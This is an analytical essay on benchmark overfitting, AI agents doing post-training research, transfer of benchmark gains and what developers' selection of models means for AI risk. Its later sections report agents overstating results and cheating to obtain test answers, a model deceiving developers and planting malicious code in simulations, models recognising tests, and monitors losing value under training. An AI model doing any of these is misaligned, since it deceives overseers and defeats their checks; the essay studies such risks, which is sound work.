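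Developers now optimise for PostTrainBench. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several systems that raise scores on the benchmark by organising the agent's work better, for example by keeping a shared record of which data helped. RSI-Dojo instead generates many similar training tasks and records how agents tackle them, so that developers can train a model in the skill.

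### Inventing a method

An agent can do well on MLE-bench or PostTrainBench with techniques that are already in the literature. Epoch AI's InnovationEval instead tests whether a model can invent a training method that improves performance as much as one from a recent human paper the model has never seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first trial, which used Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

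The agents had thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time. GPT-5.6 Sol's best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5's achieved 2%, according to the full report by Owen (2026). Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method, so their results are little evidence of whether agents can invent such methods.

One human method is a small sample, and this one was successful. Human researchers also try many ideas that fail and publish few of them, so a typical human project might fall well short of the same standard. Agents have done better on some other open problems with a clear score. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, report that their agents outperformed human researchers at training a strong model with supervision from a weaker one.

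The agents in Epoch's trial also overstated their results in their write-ups. Even if the test set is sound, a person or agent who relies on such a write-up may base the next experiment on a method that hardly works. Checking a score against the logs is easy for one project but harder when agents produce hundreds of reports.

### Will agents wear out tests faster?

Agents use a test set more than people do, but how quickly they exhaust it also depends on how they use the scores. Karpathy's script ran 700 experiments in two days. Picking the best of that many scores on a large test set would inflate the winner's score by less than a point, but the majority-vote attack could use the same number of submissions to gain about eight points on 10,000 yes-or-no labels.

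Agents might instead settle on short, general recipes that can encode little about the quirks of a test set, as they did in Bertran and colleagues' compression experiments. Bespoke Labs' *AutoResearchExam*, published in September 2026, provides further evidence. It gave agents 24 hours and unlimited submissions for each of 29 research tasks. Agents saw a validation score after each submission but never the hidden test score. Average test scores rose throughout the 24 hours. Models that submitted more did not do better on the hidden tests, though nine models are too few to detect a modest relationship.

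Bespoke Labs also condensed the agents' discoveries into a one-sentence hint and gave it to a model starting afresh. On 22 tasks, Claude Opus 5's average hidden-test reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.441 after a short run without the hint and 0.547 with it. A full search reached 0.592, so the hint provided about 70% of the improvement. For Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, the full search improved the reward much less, and the hint provided nearly all of that improvement. Most of what these searches found was evidently simple enough to state briefly, and it worked on data the agents had not seen.

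Agents differ in how they search. In a sample of 200 rounds per model, GPT-5.6 Sol did nothing but adjust the settings of an existing method in 55.5% of its rounds, compared with 7.0% for Claude Fable 5.1. Small adjustments usually bring small gains, and luck tends to account for a larger share of small gains than of large ones.

The AI company Prime Intellect found that no agent invented a fundamentally new method in a contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The best entries used techniques similar to published ones. This fits the expectation that agents would find general recipes, provided the published techniques are not themselves overfitted to old benchmarks.

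So far, the evidence suggests that agents do little damage to a reasonably large test set when they see only scores from a fixed, external grader, and much more when they can access the questions. MiniMax M2.5's method of loading GPQA and repeating it ten times can be described very briefly, but no one would expect it to generalise. Denying the agent access to the questions would have prevented this, but limiting the number of submissions would not.

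The experiments with hidden tests follow individual searches lasting at most a few days. They can't show what happens when developers train new agents on records of successful searches, which RSI-Dojo is designed to make possible. Such an agent could already have learned which tricks raised the score on a particular benchmark, so a short recipe would no longer be good evidence that the recipe generalizes.

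## Whether benchmark gains carry over to other tasks

A benchmark score can predict how well a model handles new questions of the same kind but still be a poor predictor of how well it does other tasks. The rebuilt versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet tested models only on photographs similar to the originals, and the models' rankings mostly stayed the same. They didn't measure whether a better ImageNet model is also better at spotting skin cancer. Whether gains carry over depends heavily on the other task.

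### Reusing ImageNet networks

Many people who used ImageNet networks adapted them to their own pictures, which is called transfer learning, and did not care about ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018) tested whether networks with higher ImageNet accuracy were more useful for this in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* They applied 16 networks, with ImageNet accuracies from 71.6% to 80.8%, to 12 other datasets of subjects such as food, birds, cars and textures.

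ImageNet accuracy had a correlation of 0.99 with average accuracy on the other datasets when each network was left unchanged and only a simple classifier was trained on its internal features. The correlation was 0.96 when the whole network was trained further on each dataset. It fell to 0.55 when networks of the same design were trained from scratch, although it was 0.86 on the five largest datasets. These averages hide a good deal of variation between datasets.

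The correlation of 0.99 also depended on retraining all the networks with the same settings. For networks as their developers had released them, the correlation was low and not significant. Kornblith and colleagues traced this to four common training choices, including dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. These choices changed ImageNet accuracy by less than a point. Together, though, they made the features worse for other datasets by about as much as the gap between the best and worst of the 16 networks. A search guided by ImageNet accuracy will keep a choice that gains half a point there, even if it lowers accuracy on other datasets. In this case, the drop was much smaller when the whole network received further training.

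### Pictures from clinics, farms and forests

All 12 of those datasets came from the web, as ImageNet did. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (2023), Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt instead used six datasets that specialists had assembled for practical purposes. They tuned 19 networks, with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83%, on each dataset. The table covers only the networks above 70%. It shows how many points, on a 100-point scale, the score on each task rose per point of ImageNet accuracy.

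| Task | Gain per ImageNet point | Correlation with ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Locating proteins in microscope images | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Identifying animals in camera-trap photographs | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Detecting melanoma | 0.05 | 0.44 |
| Diagnosing diseased cassava leaves | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Grading diabetic eye disease | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Classifying land use from satellite images | 0.00 | 0.05 |

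At these rates, going from 70% to 83% on ImageNet would add about 3.8 points on the protein task and 0.1 on the eye disease task. The satellite result means little, because most of the networks already scored above 99%. But scores on the eye disease task had plenty of room to improve. Varying the colours and shapes of the training pictures raised them by about three points, while switching from one standard network to a deeper one with higher ImageNet accuracy did not help.

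Leaving out the weaker networks narrows the range of scores, which tends to lower correlations. Across all 19 networks the trends looked much stronger, so the large early advances on ImageNet did help with these tasks, while most later ones helped little. Fang and colleagues also repeated the test on CIFAR-10 with their own methods and found a strong correlation, so their methods do not explain the difference. They suspect it is due to the source of the pictures. A large network trained on web pictures tends to do well on other web pictures, but microscope slides may look unlike anything it has seen.

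The main ImageNet designs kept their ranking on ImageNot. This fits this explanation, because ImageNot's pictures, though very different, also came from the web. *ImageNot* (Salaudeen and Hardt, 2024) found that each design's improvement over earlier ones was also similar on the two datasets. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, there were six designs, which would fall into the same order by chance only once in 720 times. But they represent years of large advances, so they were fairly easy to rank. The result shows that progress did not depend on ImageNet's particular pictures or categories, and it doesn't contradict the weak results on medical images.

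*Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?* (2021) describes training 500 network designs on ImageNet and several other datasets. Performance on ImageNet was a decent guide to the best design for many of the other datasets, but on three of them, some of the best ImageNet designs did extremely badly.

### Published improvements to the Transformer

Researchers have proposed many changes to the Transformer design used in most language models, usually with results showing that the change helps, but few have caught on. To find out why, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, implemented dozens of them in one codebase. They trained each version on the same web text with the same settings, keeping either its size or its computation close to that of a 223-million-parameter baseline. They then compared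 the versions on language understanding, summarisation, question answering and translation.

Most changes did not meaningfully improve performance. Those that did were usually minor, made the model larger or slower, or came from people who had worked in the same codebase. The Evolved Transformer, which an automated architecture search had produced from the original design, was among the disappointing changes. It matched the baseline on translation (26.58 against 26.62) and did better on language understanding, but scored 10.76 against 17.78 on summarisation.

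Narang and colleagues checked whether coding errors or poorly chosen settings explained their results. They asked the inventors of 12 techniques to review the code, and all six who replied confirmed that it was correct. They also tried 25 configurations of one unsuccessful design, the Universal Transformer, and none matched the baseline. They concluded that many improvements probably depend on details of the original code or task. The same pattern could also arise from luck, or from inventors tuning their own methods more carefully than the baseline. The shared settings may also have suited the baseline better than some of the techniques compared with it.

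Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B*, repeated the exercise with 19 mostly newer changes and a baseline of 1.2 billion parameters. They scored each model by its average over 12 benchmarks. To judge which differences were real, they trained the baseline three times and used the standard deviation of its scores, 0.21 points. Six changes appeared to help, six appeared to hurt, and seven made no clear difference. Even if none of the 19 had any effect, at least one would have a 62% chance of passing an ordinary 5% significance test. After they corrected for this, only two improvements remained significant, of 0.9 and 0.7 points.

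Next they trained some of the models at 3 billion parameters. One of the two confirmed improvements, HybridNorm, failed to train in all three attempts. Seven other promising changes all beat the baseline, by 0.9 to 1.7 points, but their ranking changed. The agreement is encouraging, but all seven were compared with the same single baseline run, so if that run was unlucky, all seven would look better than they are.

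The two studies suggest that few published ideas work well in other settings, at least for changes to the Transformer. But researchers don't have to adopt every published idea. Two of the small changes that worked for Narang and colleagues, an activation function called SwiGLU and a simpler way of normalising a layer's values, are now standard, and Zhao and colleagues included both in their baseline. Other groups evidently tried the published changes and kept some that worked for them. This was a second round of selection, on different code and data, which a new paper's reported gain has not yet been through.

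### A common factor in language model scores

A language model can attempt almost any written task, so its scores on very different benchmarks are easy to compare. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks in a set of 17. The median was 0.68 for pairs from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, only a little below the 0.79 for pairs from the same category.

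The Epoch Capabilities Index relies on these correlations to combine 39 benchmarks into one number per model. The index estimates the models' abilities and the benchmarks' difficulties together. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which sets out the method, compares this to rating both chess players and chess puzzles.

In late 2025, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models. That sum accounted for about half of the variation and gave every benchmark shown a positive weight, so models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others. A second, barely significant pattern separated Anthropic's Claude models from the rest. The Claude models were relatively good at tasks that involve operating a computer and relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics.

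Some of the agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones, since models released years apart differ on almost any task, as Epoch AI points out. The analysis also filled in missing scores using the scores of similar models, which may have made the benchmarks look more alike than they are.

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the common factor. The "deep" explanation is that one underlying ability improves performance on everything. The "contingent" explanation is that there are many separate abilities, and developers pay to improve all of them because customers want them. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. But if the deep explanation is right, a model with higher scores should also be better at work that no benchmark covers, whereas if the contingent one is right, it will be better only if its developer also trained it for something similar. Claude's uneven profile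 is slight evidence for the contingent explanation, since it matches Anthropic's known emphasis on coding agents.

One way to tell whether benchmark gains reflect general ability or narrower skills is to test models on something unusual that they can't have seen in training. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), a benchmark in which models forecast events in simulated worlds, comes fairly close to this. Its overall score correlated at 0.86 with Epoch's index (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 0.93). This correlation suggests a fairly general ability, although forecasting also draws on arithmetic and probability, which developers train for. The benchmark separated strong models from weak ones but could not reliably rank models of similar strength. The drops on altered coding tasks suggest narrower skills, unless the altered tasks were simply harder.

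### Test scores and paid work

Benchmark scores also predict which models people prefer. *Frontier Lag* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.93 between Epoch's index and Chatbot Arena ratings across 53 models. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) estimates demand for 93 model versions and finds that it rises strongly with benchmark-based measures of capability. But customers read benchmark scores, so some of that demand may come from publicity about the scores rather than from the models' usefulness.

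The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes more cautiously that benchmark results often overestimate how useful AI systems are in real settings, where conditions keep changing. This is compatible with the high correlations. If every model did exactly half as well at a job as on a test, the test would rank the models perfectly but still greatly overstate how well they could do the job. An employer choosing between two models can therefore learn more from benchmark scores than one deciding whether a model can do the job at all. Recent benchmarks built from economically valuable tasks, including real remote jobs, are more relevant to the second decision.

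### Why hidden questions do not keep a benchmark useful

If leaked questions were the main reason that scores rise, benchmarks with private questions should stay difficult for longer. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, looked for such a difference among 60 language benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated when its scores can no longer separate the best models. Their index compares the gap between the highest score, s₁, and the fifth highest, s₅, with the standard error of that gap:

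saturation = e^(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / standard error

The index is 1 when the top five models are tied and approaches 0 as they spread out. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 were highly saturated, with an index of at least 0.7. The 4 private benchmarks had about the same distribution of saturation as the 56 public ones.

This suggests that leakage is not the main driver, because developers can't train on questions they have never had, but the evidence is weak. Even if exactly two of the four private benchmarks were saturated, the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 93%. Developers may also have obtained some private questions, as OpenAI did with FrontierMath. The index also measures how closely the top models cluster, not how fast their scores rose, so a leak to only one developer could make a benchmark look less saturated by putting that developer's model far ahead.

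The count of 29 also depends on an unusual way of calculating the standard error. To keep very large benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues treated a test with n questions as if it had only √n. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, which gives an index of 0.92. With the ordinary standard error, the index would be about 0.14, which counts as low. The ranking of benchmarks by saturation is more reliable, since it changed little under other choices.

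Private benchmarks saturate too, and the simplest explanation is that models have really improved. A model that has become better at mathematics will solve more problems, whether they are hidden or public. But developers can also raise scores on hidden questions by training for the test, provided they know the questions' format and subject. Strong models may have similar scores because their developers use similar methods and data, or because faulty questions keep all of them below 100%. A small test may also be too noisy to separate them.

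Akhtar and colleagues put more weight on the years developers spend optimizing for the same fixed test, but acknowledge that their data can't establish the cause. They found that 54.5% of benchmarks over five years old were saturated, compared with 42.9% of those under two. The difference was not statistically significant on its own, although age was among the more consistent predictors of saturation in a model that included other benchmark properties. Ordinary progress would produce the same pattern, because more generations of models have been tested on older benchmarks.

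LiveBench regularly replaces its questions, but this had not kept the leading models' scores apart. The top five were within 1.1 points of each other, even though they scored only around 79%. LiveBench was one of the most saturated benchmarks, with an index of 0.99, which would still be about 0.7 with the ordinary standard error.

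## What the outer loop adds to arguments about AI risk

An inflated score on a benchmark of photographs or school mathematics mostly wastes money and research time. Arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe usually start from a more alarming possibility, that a system will pursue its own goals against people's wishes. But developers who select models by score could also push AI in a direction nobody wants, even if none of the models pursued a goal. The potential harm depends partly on how much selection makes scores diverge from what they are meant to measure, and research on benchmarks provides some evidence about that.

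### Getting what people measure

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave the best-known version of this argument in the first half of *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019). Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly. A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Bob can't use this kind of experiment to find out whether Alice would help create the kind of society he wants.

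Machine learning widens the gap between these two kinds of goal because it can search through far more strategies than people can. Organisations rely on proxies, such as profit for a company or reported crime for a police force. A strong enough search will find ways to improve the proxy alone, such as suppressing complaints to lower reported crime. Christiano expects people to notice and fix flaws in the measures for a while, until society becomes too complex for them to work out the fixes by reasoning. The fixes would then also depend on trial and error against some easily measured objective. Millions of systems pursuing simple goals would resist large attempts at reform.

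None of this requires a model that hides its intentions. But by the end of the story, the AI systems reason better than people and steer society towards measured goals, so the argument only partly applies to models that don't pursue goals.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) explains how AI could become very powerful without any single system driving the process. AI can automate more and more of the tasks in AI research and development. The technology then improves faster and faster through many separate tools and teams, and no single system has to rewrite itself. This process produces agents, among other things, but does not depend on them. The AI agents that now train and tune other models fit this picture fairly well, although they do development work as well as being products of it.

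Drexler uses this picture mainly to argue that advanced AI could be easier to control than people feared, since a collection of services need not behave like one agent with one objective. But he also sees "ample risks". AI services could help bad actors or make applications more addictive, and competition may favour systems whose messages are appealing in harmful ways.

### How well benchmarks support the argument

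Benchmark research clearly supports the claim that a search favours whatever its score measures. Kornblith and colleagues found that some training choices barely changed ImageNet accuracy but made networks' features much less useful on other image datasets. On Chatbot Arena, a version of Llama 4 Maverick won votes with long, heavily formatted answers and ranked far above the version Meta released.

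The evidence is weaker that a larger search by itself creates a dangerous gap between scores and what they are meant to measure. If luck with the test items is the only error in a score, picking the best of a million equally good candidates instead of the best of a thousand raises the winner's expected score by about a third of a percentage point on a test of 10,000 photographs. Years of reusing the same test seem to have inflated ImageNet scores by a few points at most. The large distortions came from leaked answers, training toward the test and models tailored to voters, all of which can happen with very few candidates.

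Christiano's examples are more like those cases than like luck. A survey of life satisfaction could have ten million respondents and still fail to distinguish people who live well from people who merely say they do. A search could find ways to widen the gap between how well people say they live and how well they actually live, and a larger sample would not reveal it. ImageNet's good record offers little reassurance about goals of this kind, because ImageNet has labels that people can check.

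People have repaired benchmarks fairly successfully so far. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, Arena tightened its rules after the Maverick episode, and Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath. In each case someone could check the score against something else, such as the text of a problem or the publicly downloadable version of a model. It is much harder to find an independent check on whether an adviser has left someone better informed.

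FrontierMath also gives a small preview of Christiano's later stage, because it took an AI-assisted review to flag many of the errors in problems that specialists had written. AI can therefore help people repair their measures. This would become worrying if people could no longer confirm what the AI had found, but they can still check errors in mathematical problems. Benchmarks provide hardly any evidence of organised resistance to repairs. Companies have commercial reasons to defend tests on which they score well, but OpenAI abandoned a test on which it had been reporting its own progress.

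### Whether people could correct the process in time

Many people would reply that selection without a planning model is slow, visible and correctable. A model without goals does not notice or resist its developers' plans to replace it. Developers can find a flaw in a measure only by trial and error, and other people can discover it from the results. On this view, selection by developers can cause a lot of waste and some harm, but human extinction or a permanent loss of control would require models with goals.

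Christiano accepts much of this, writing in the comments on *What failure looks like* that developers who only had trouble specifying goals could probably still build systems that avoid killing people. For Christiano, the reason to fear an AI killing everyone is a failure of inner alignment, in which training produces a system whose goals differ from the objective it was trained on. Carl Shulman, also commenting, doubts that the world would stay for long in a state where measures had gone wrong but people still had some control. People with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to align later systems and to undo harms such as the manipulation caused by maximising clicks on Facebook. If they could no longer do that, they would soon lose nearly all control.

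"Correctable" has the best support of the three claims in the reply. The outer loop is no longer always slow, since AI agents can run hundreds of small experiments in a few days. Training a very large model still takes far longer. The loop is also not always visible. Nobody outside Meta and Arena knows the ratings of Meta's private variants, and the cheating in the PetFinder.my contest went unnoticed for nine months despite a nearly perfect score.

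Some severe harms could also happen without a goal-directed model. A developer who selects for skill in biology or hacking may produce a tool that helps a criminal, in which case the dangerous goals belong to the criminal. An organisation could also cause an accident by trusting a model with important work because of a score that is weak evidence of how well the model does that work.

An accident at one hospital or power company is usually recoverable. It would be worse if many organisations chose models from the top of the same leaderboard and those models all failed together. The ImageNet classifiers that Mania and colleagues compared made many of the same mistakes. This similarity helped keep benchmark rankings reliable, but it would also make failures coincide. Nobody knows whether language models doing real work share mistakes to the same degree, so the size of this risk is quite uncertain.

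### Whether selection favours models with goals

In the second half of his essay, Christiano challenges the reply's assumption that developers' selection and models' goals are separate problems. If training or trial and error by engineers produces a model that seeks influence, that model has a reason to do well on any test its developers use, because they will give it more to do if it does well. Developers therefore can't rely on scores to weed it out. Christiano adds that favouring models that "seem nice" may only favour those that are best at seeming nice.

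The argument is weakest on how often such models would arise, which Christiano admits he doesn't know. Influence-seekers could be common, because many different goals would make influence useful, while the goal that developers intend is a narrow target. But developers improve models gradually, so a model may already be doing roughly what they want before it is sophisticated enough for seeking influence to help its score.

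Such a trait is also more likely to spread if it raises scores than if it merely fails to lower them. Suppose 1% of candidate models have the trait. In each round, developers keep the best-scoring tenth and build the next candidates from them, and models with the trait pass it on to their successors. If the trait makes no difference to scores, the share of models with it should stay at about 1%. If it raises scores by half a standard deviation on average, the share reaches about 2% after one round and more than half after six. Real development is less tidy, but even a modest advantage can add up when each generation is built from the best scorers of the last.

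Developers now score models on long tasks that take planning and persistence, so they are selecting for the pursuit of goals in an ordinary sense, but not necessarily for influence-seeking. An agent can work stubbornly on a bug and stop when it has fixed it. Drexler argues that optimisation pressure sharpens a system's focus on its task, which is plausible if anything else the system does takes time and lowers its score. The argument is less convincing when ignoring a restriction helps to finish the task, because selection for results would favour models that ignore restrictions unless the scoring penalises them for doing so.

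### Revising a model until it passes

Developers can penalise it by testing for safety as well as ability, but the safety tests then become part of the outer loop too. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), an early study of these tests, found that some measured almost nothing separate from ability. It combined the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ability benchmarks, such as MMLU and GSM8K, into one number per model, then calculated that number's rank correlation with scores on various safety benchmarks.

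Two tests that they classed as measures of alignment rate how much people like a model's answers, or estimate this with another language model.

| Test | Correlation with general ability | Correlation with training computation |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (80 conversations) | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.62 | 0.62 |

The ability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other, so these two tests correlated with general ability about as strongly as ordinary ability tests do. A company could raise both scores by training a larger model and then advertise the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. With at most 26 models, the correlation for Chatbot Arena could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.8. A high correlation also doesn't prove that a test is unrelated to safety, because a more able model may cause fewer accidents. But the study was a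 fair warning about the tests of its time, and Ren and colleagues recommended that new safety benchmarks report their correlation with ability.

Newer safety tests check for deception or unauthorised actions, which larger models do not necessarily avoid. Their main weakness in the outer loop is that a developer may keep revising a model until it passes. Suppose 20% of new models are unsafe, and a test passes 95% of the safe ones and 10% of the unsafe ones. A model that passes on the first attempt has a 2.6% chance of being unsafe.

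The developer's response to a failed test affects the risk more than the number of attempts does. If the developer discards the model and starts again with an unrelated one, the first to pass still has a 2.6% chance of being unsafe. If the developer instead makes superficial changes that leave any fault in place, and each new version of an unsafe model has another 10% chance of passing, a version that passes within ten attempts has a 14% chance of being unsafe. If the developer trains the model on the test's own scenarios until even an unsafe model is sure to pass, the test provides no information and the chance returns to 20%. A developer who finds the fault and removes it can bring the risk well below 2.6%.

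OpenAI made a decision of this kind in September 2026. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that the company scrapped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of concerns its researchers had raised during testing. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). The safety tests worked as intended and stopped a release that would have brought in money.

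Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, reports that OpenAI said it would build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model while working on these faults. That is a sensible way to repair a model, but it also selects models by their results on alignment tests. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, but the release does not show that the company tuned it to the tests GPT-6.1 Astra had failed. To judge how much a pass means, outsiders would need to know whether OpenAI had kept some tests out of the revision process, as the Allen Institute did with half of its benchmarks for Tülu 3.

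Tests are also only one of OpenAI's precautions. *Managing frontier AI risk* describes confining models to sealed-off environments during research and monitoring their behaviour when staff use them. Monitoring can catch faults that the tests missed, because real work includes situations nobody thought to test. But if developers train models to avoid setting off the monitor, the monitor could lose some of its value in the same way a test can.

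### Models that recognise a test

A safety test can also become less informative if the model recognises it. In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published results for GPT-6 Astra, the version before the one OpenAI shelved. In simulations, the model delivered malicious code to software projects and used fake identities to deceive developers. It did such things more often than earlier OpenAI models. Jackson notes that it often appeared aware that it was in a simulation. The institute's Robert Kirk still found the behaviour concerning, because the model was unsure whether it was in a simulation and also attacked targets it had described as real.

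Suppose that a company's newer models attacked less in such simulations than its older ones, and more often described the scenario as a test. The lower attack rate could mean that the company had made the models safer, that the newer models behave better when a scenario appears to be a test, or both. The second explanation would make the result weaker evidence of how they behave elsewhere.

Recognising a simulation didn't always stop GPT-6 Astra from attacking, so the newer models' remarks alone would not settle the matter. Researchers could compare runs in which a model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't, though a model may suspect a test without mentioning it. A better experiment would make the scenarios more realistic and check whether attacks become more common. Even a clear link would not show that developers had selected models for recognising tests, because more able models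 may just be better at noticing an artificial situation. But if developers keep revising models against the same artificial scenarios, they will reward good behaviour in those scenarios, whatever produces it.

### Gaming by developers and gaming by models

In 2026, some AI agents obtained test answers without their developers having arranged it. This may affect the score in the same way as training on leaked questions, but it has different implications for safety. A model trained on the answers may simply recall them, so its score isn't evidence that it behaves badly. An agent that breaks a rule to get the answers has shown how it may act when a shortcut is available. It might do the same in work that nobody is scoring, where the result could be a falsified report or a disabled safeguard.

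The remedies differ too. Disclosure rules and limits on submissions can restrain a company, but an agent may ignore them and may mislead its own developer before anyone else. Stopping an agent from cheating requires keeping the benchmark's answers out of its reach and inspecting what it did, as the judge in PostTrainBench does.

Developers can make this behaviour more common without meaning to. If some variants of an agent cheat and others don't, a developer who compares only their scores will tend to keep the ones that cheat, and may build the next generation from them. This is the most concrete way the outer loop could favour models that pursue results against people's wishes. It is not inevitable. The second-best agent in the March 2026 PostTrainBench results scored nearly as well as the best and was never flagged for breaking a rule, so a developer willing to read the logs could have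 chosen it instead.
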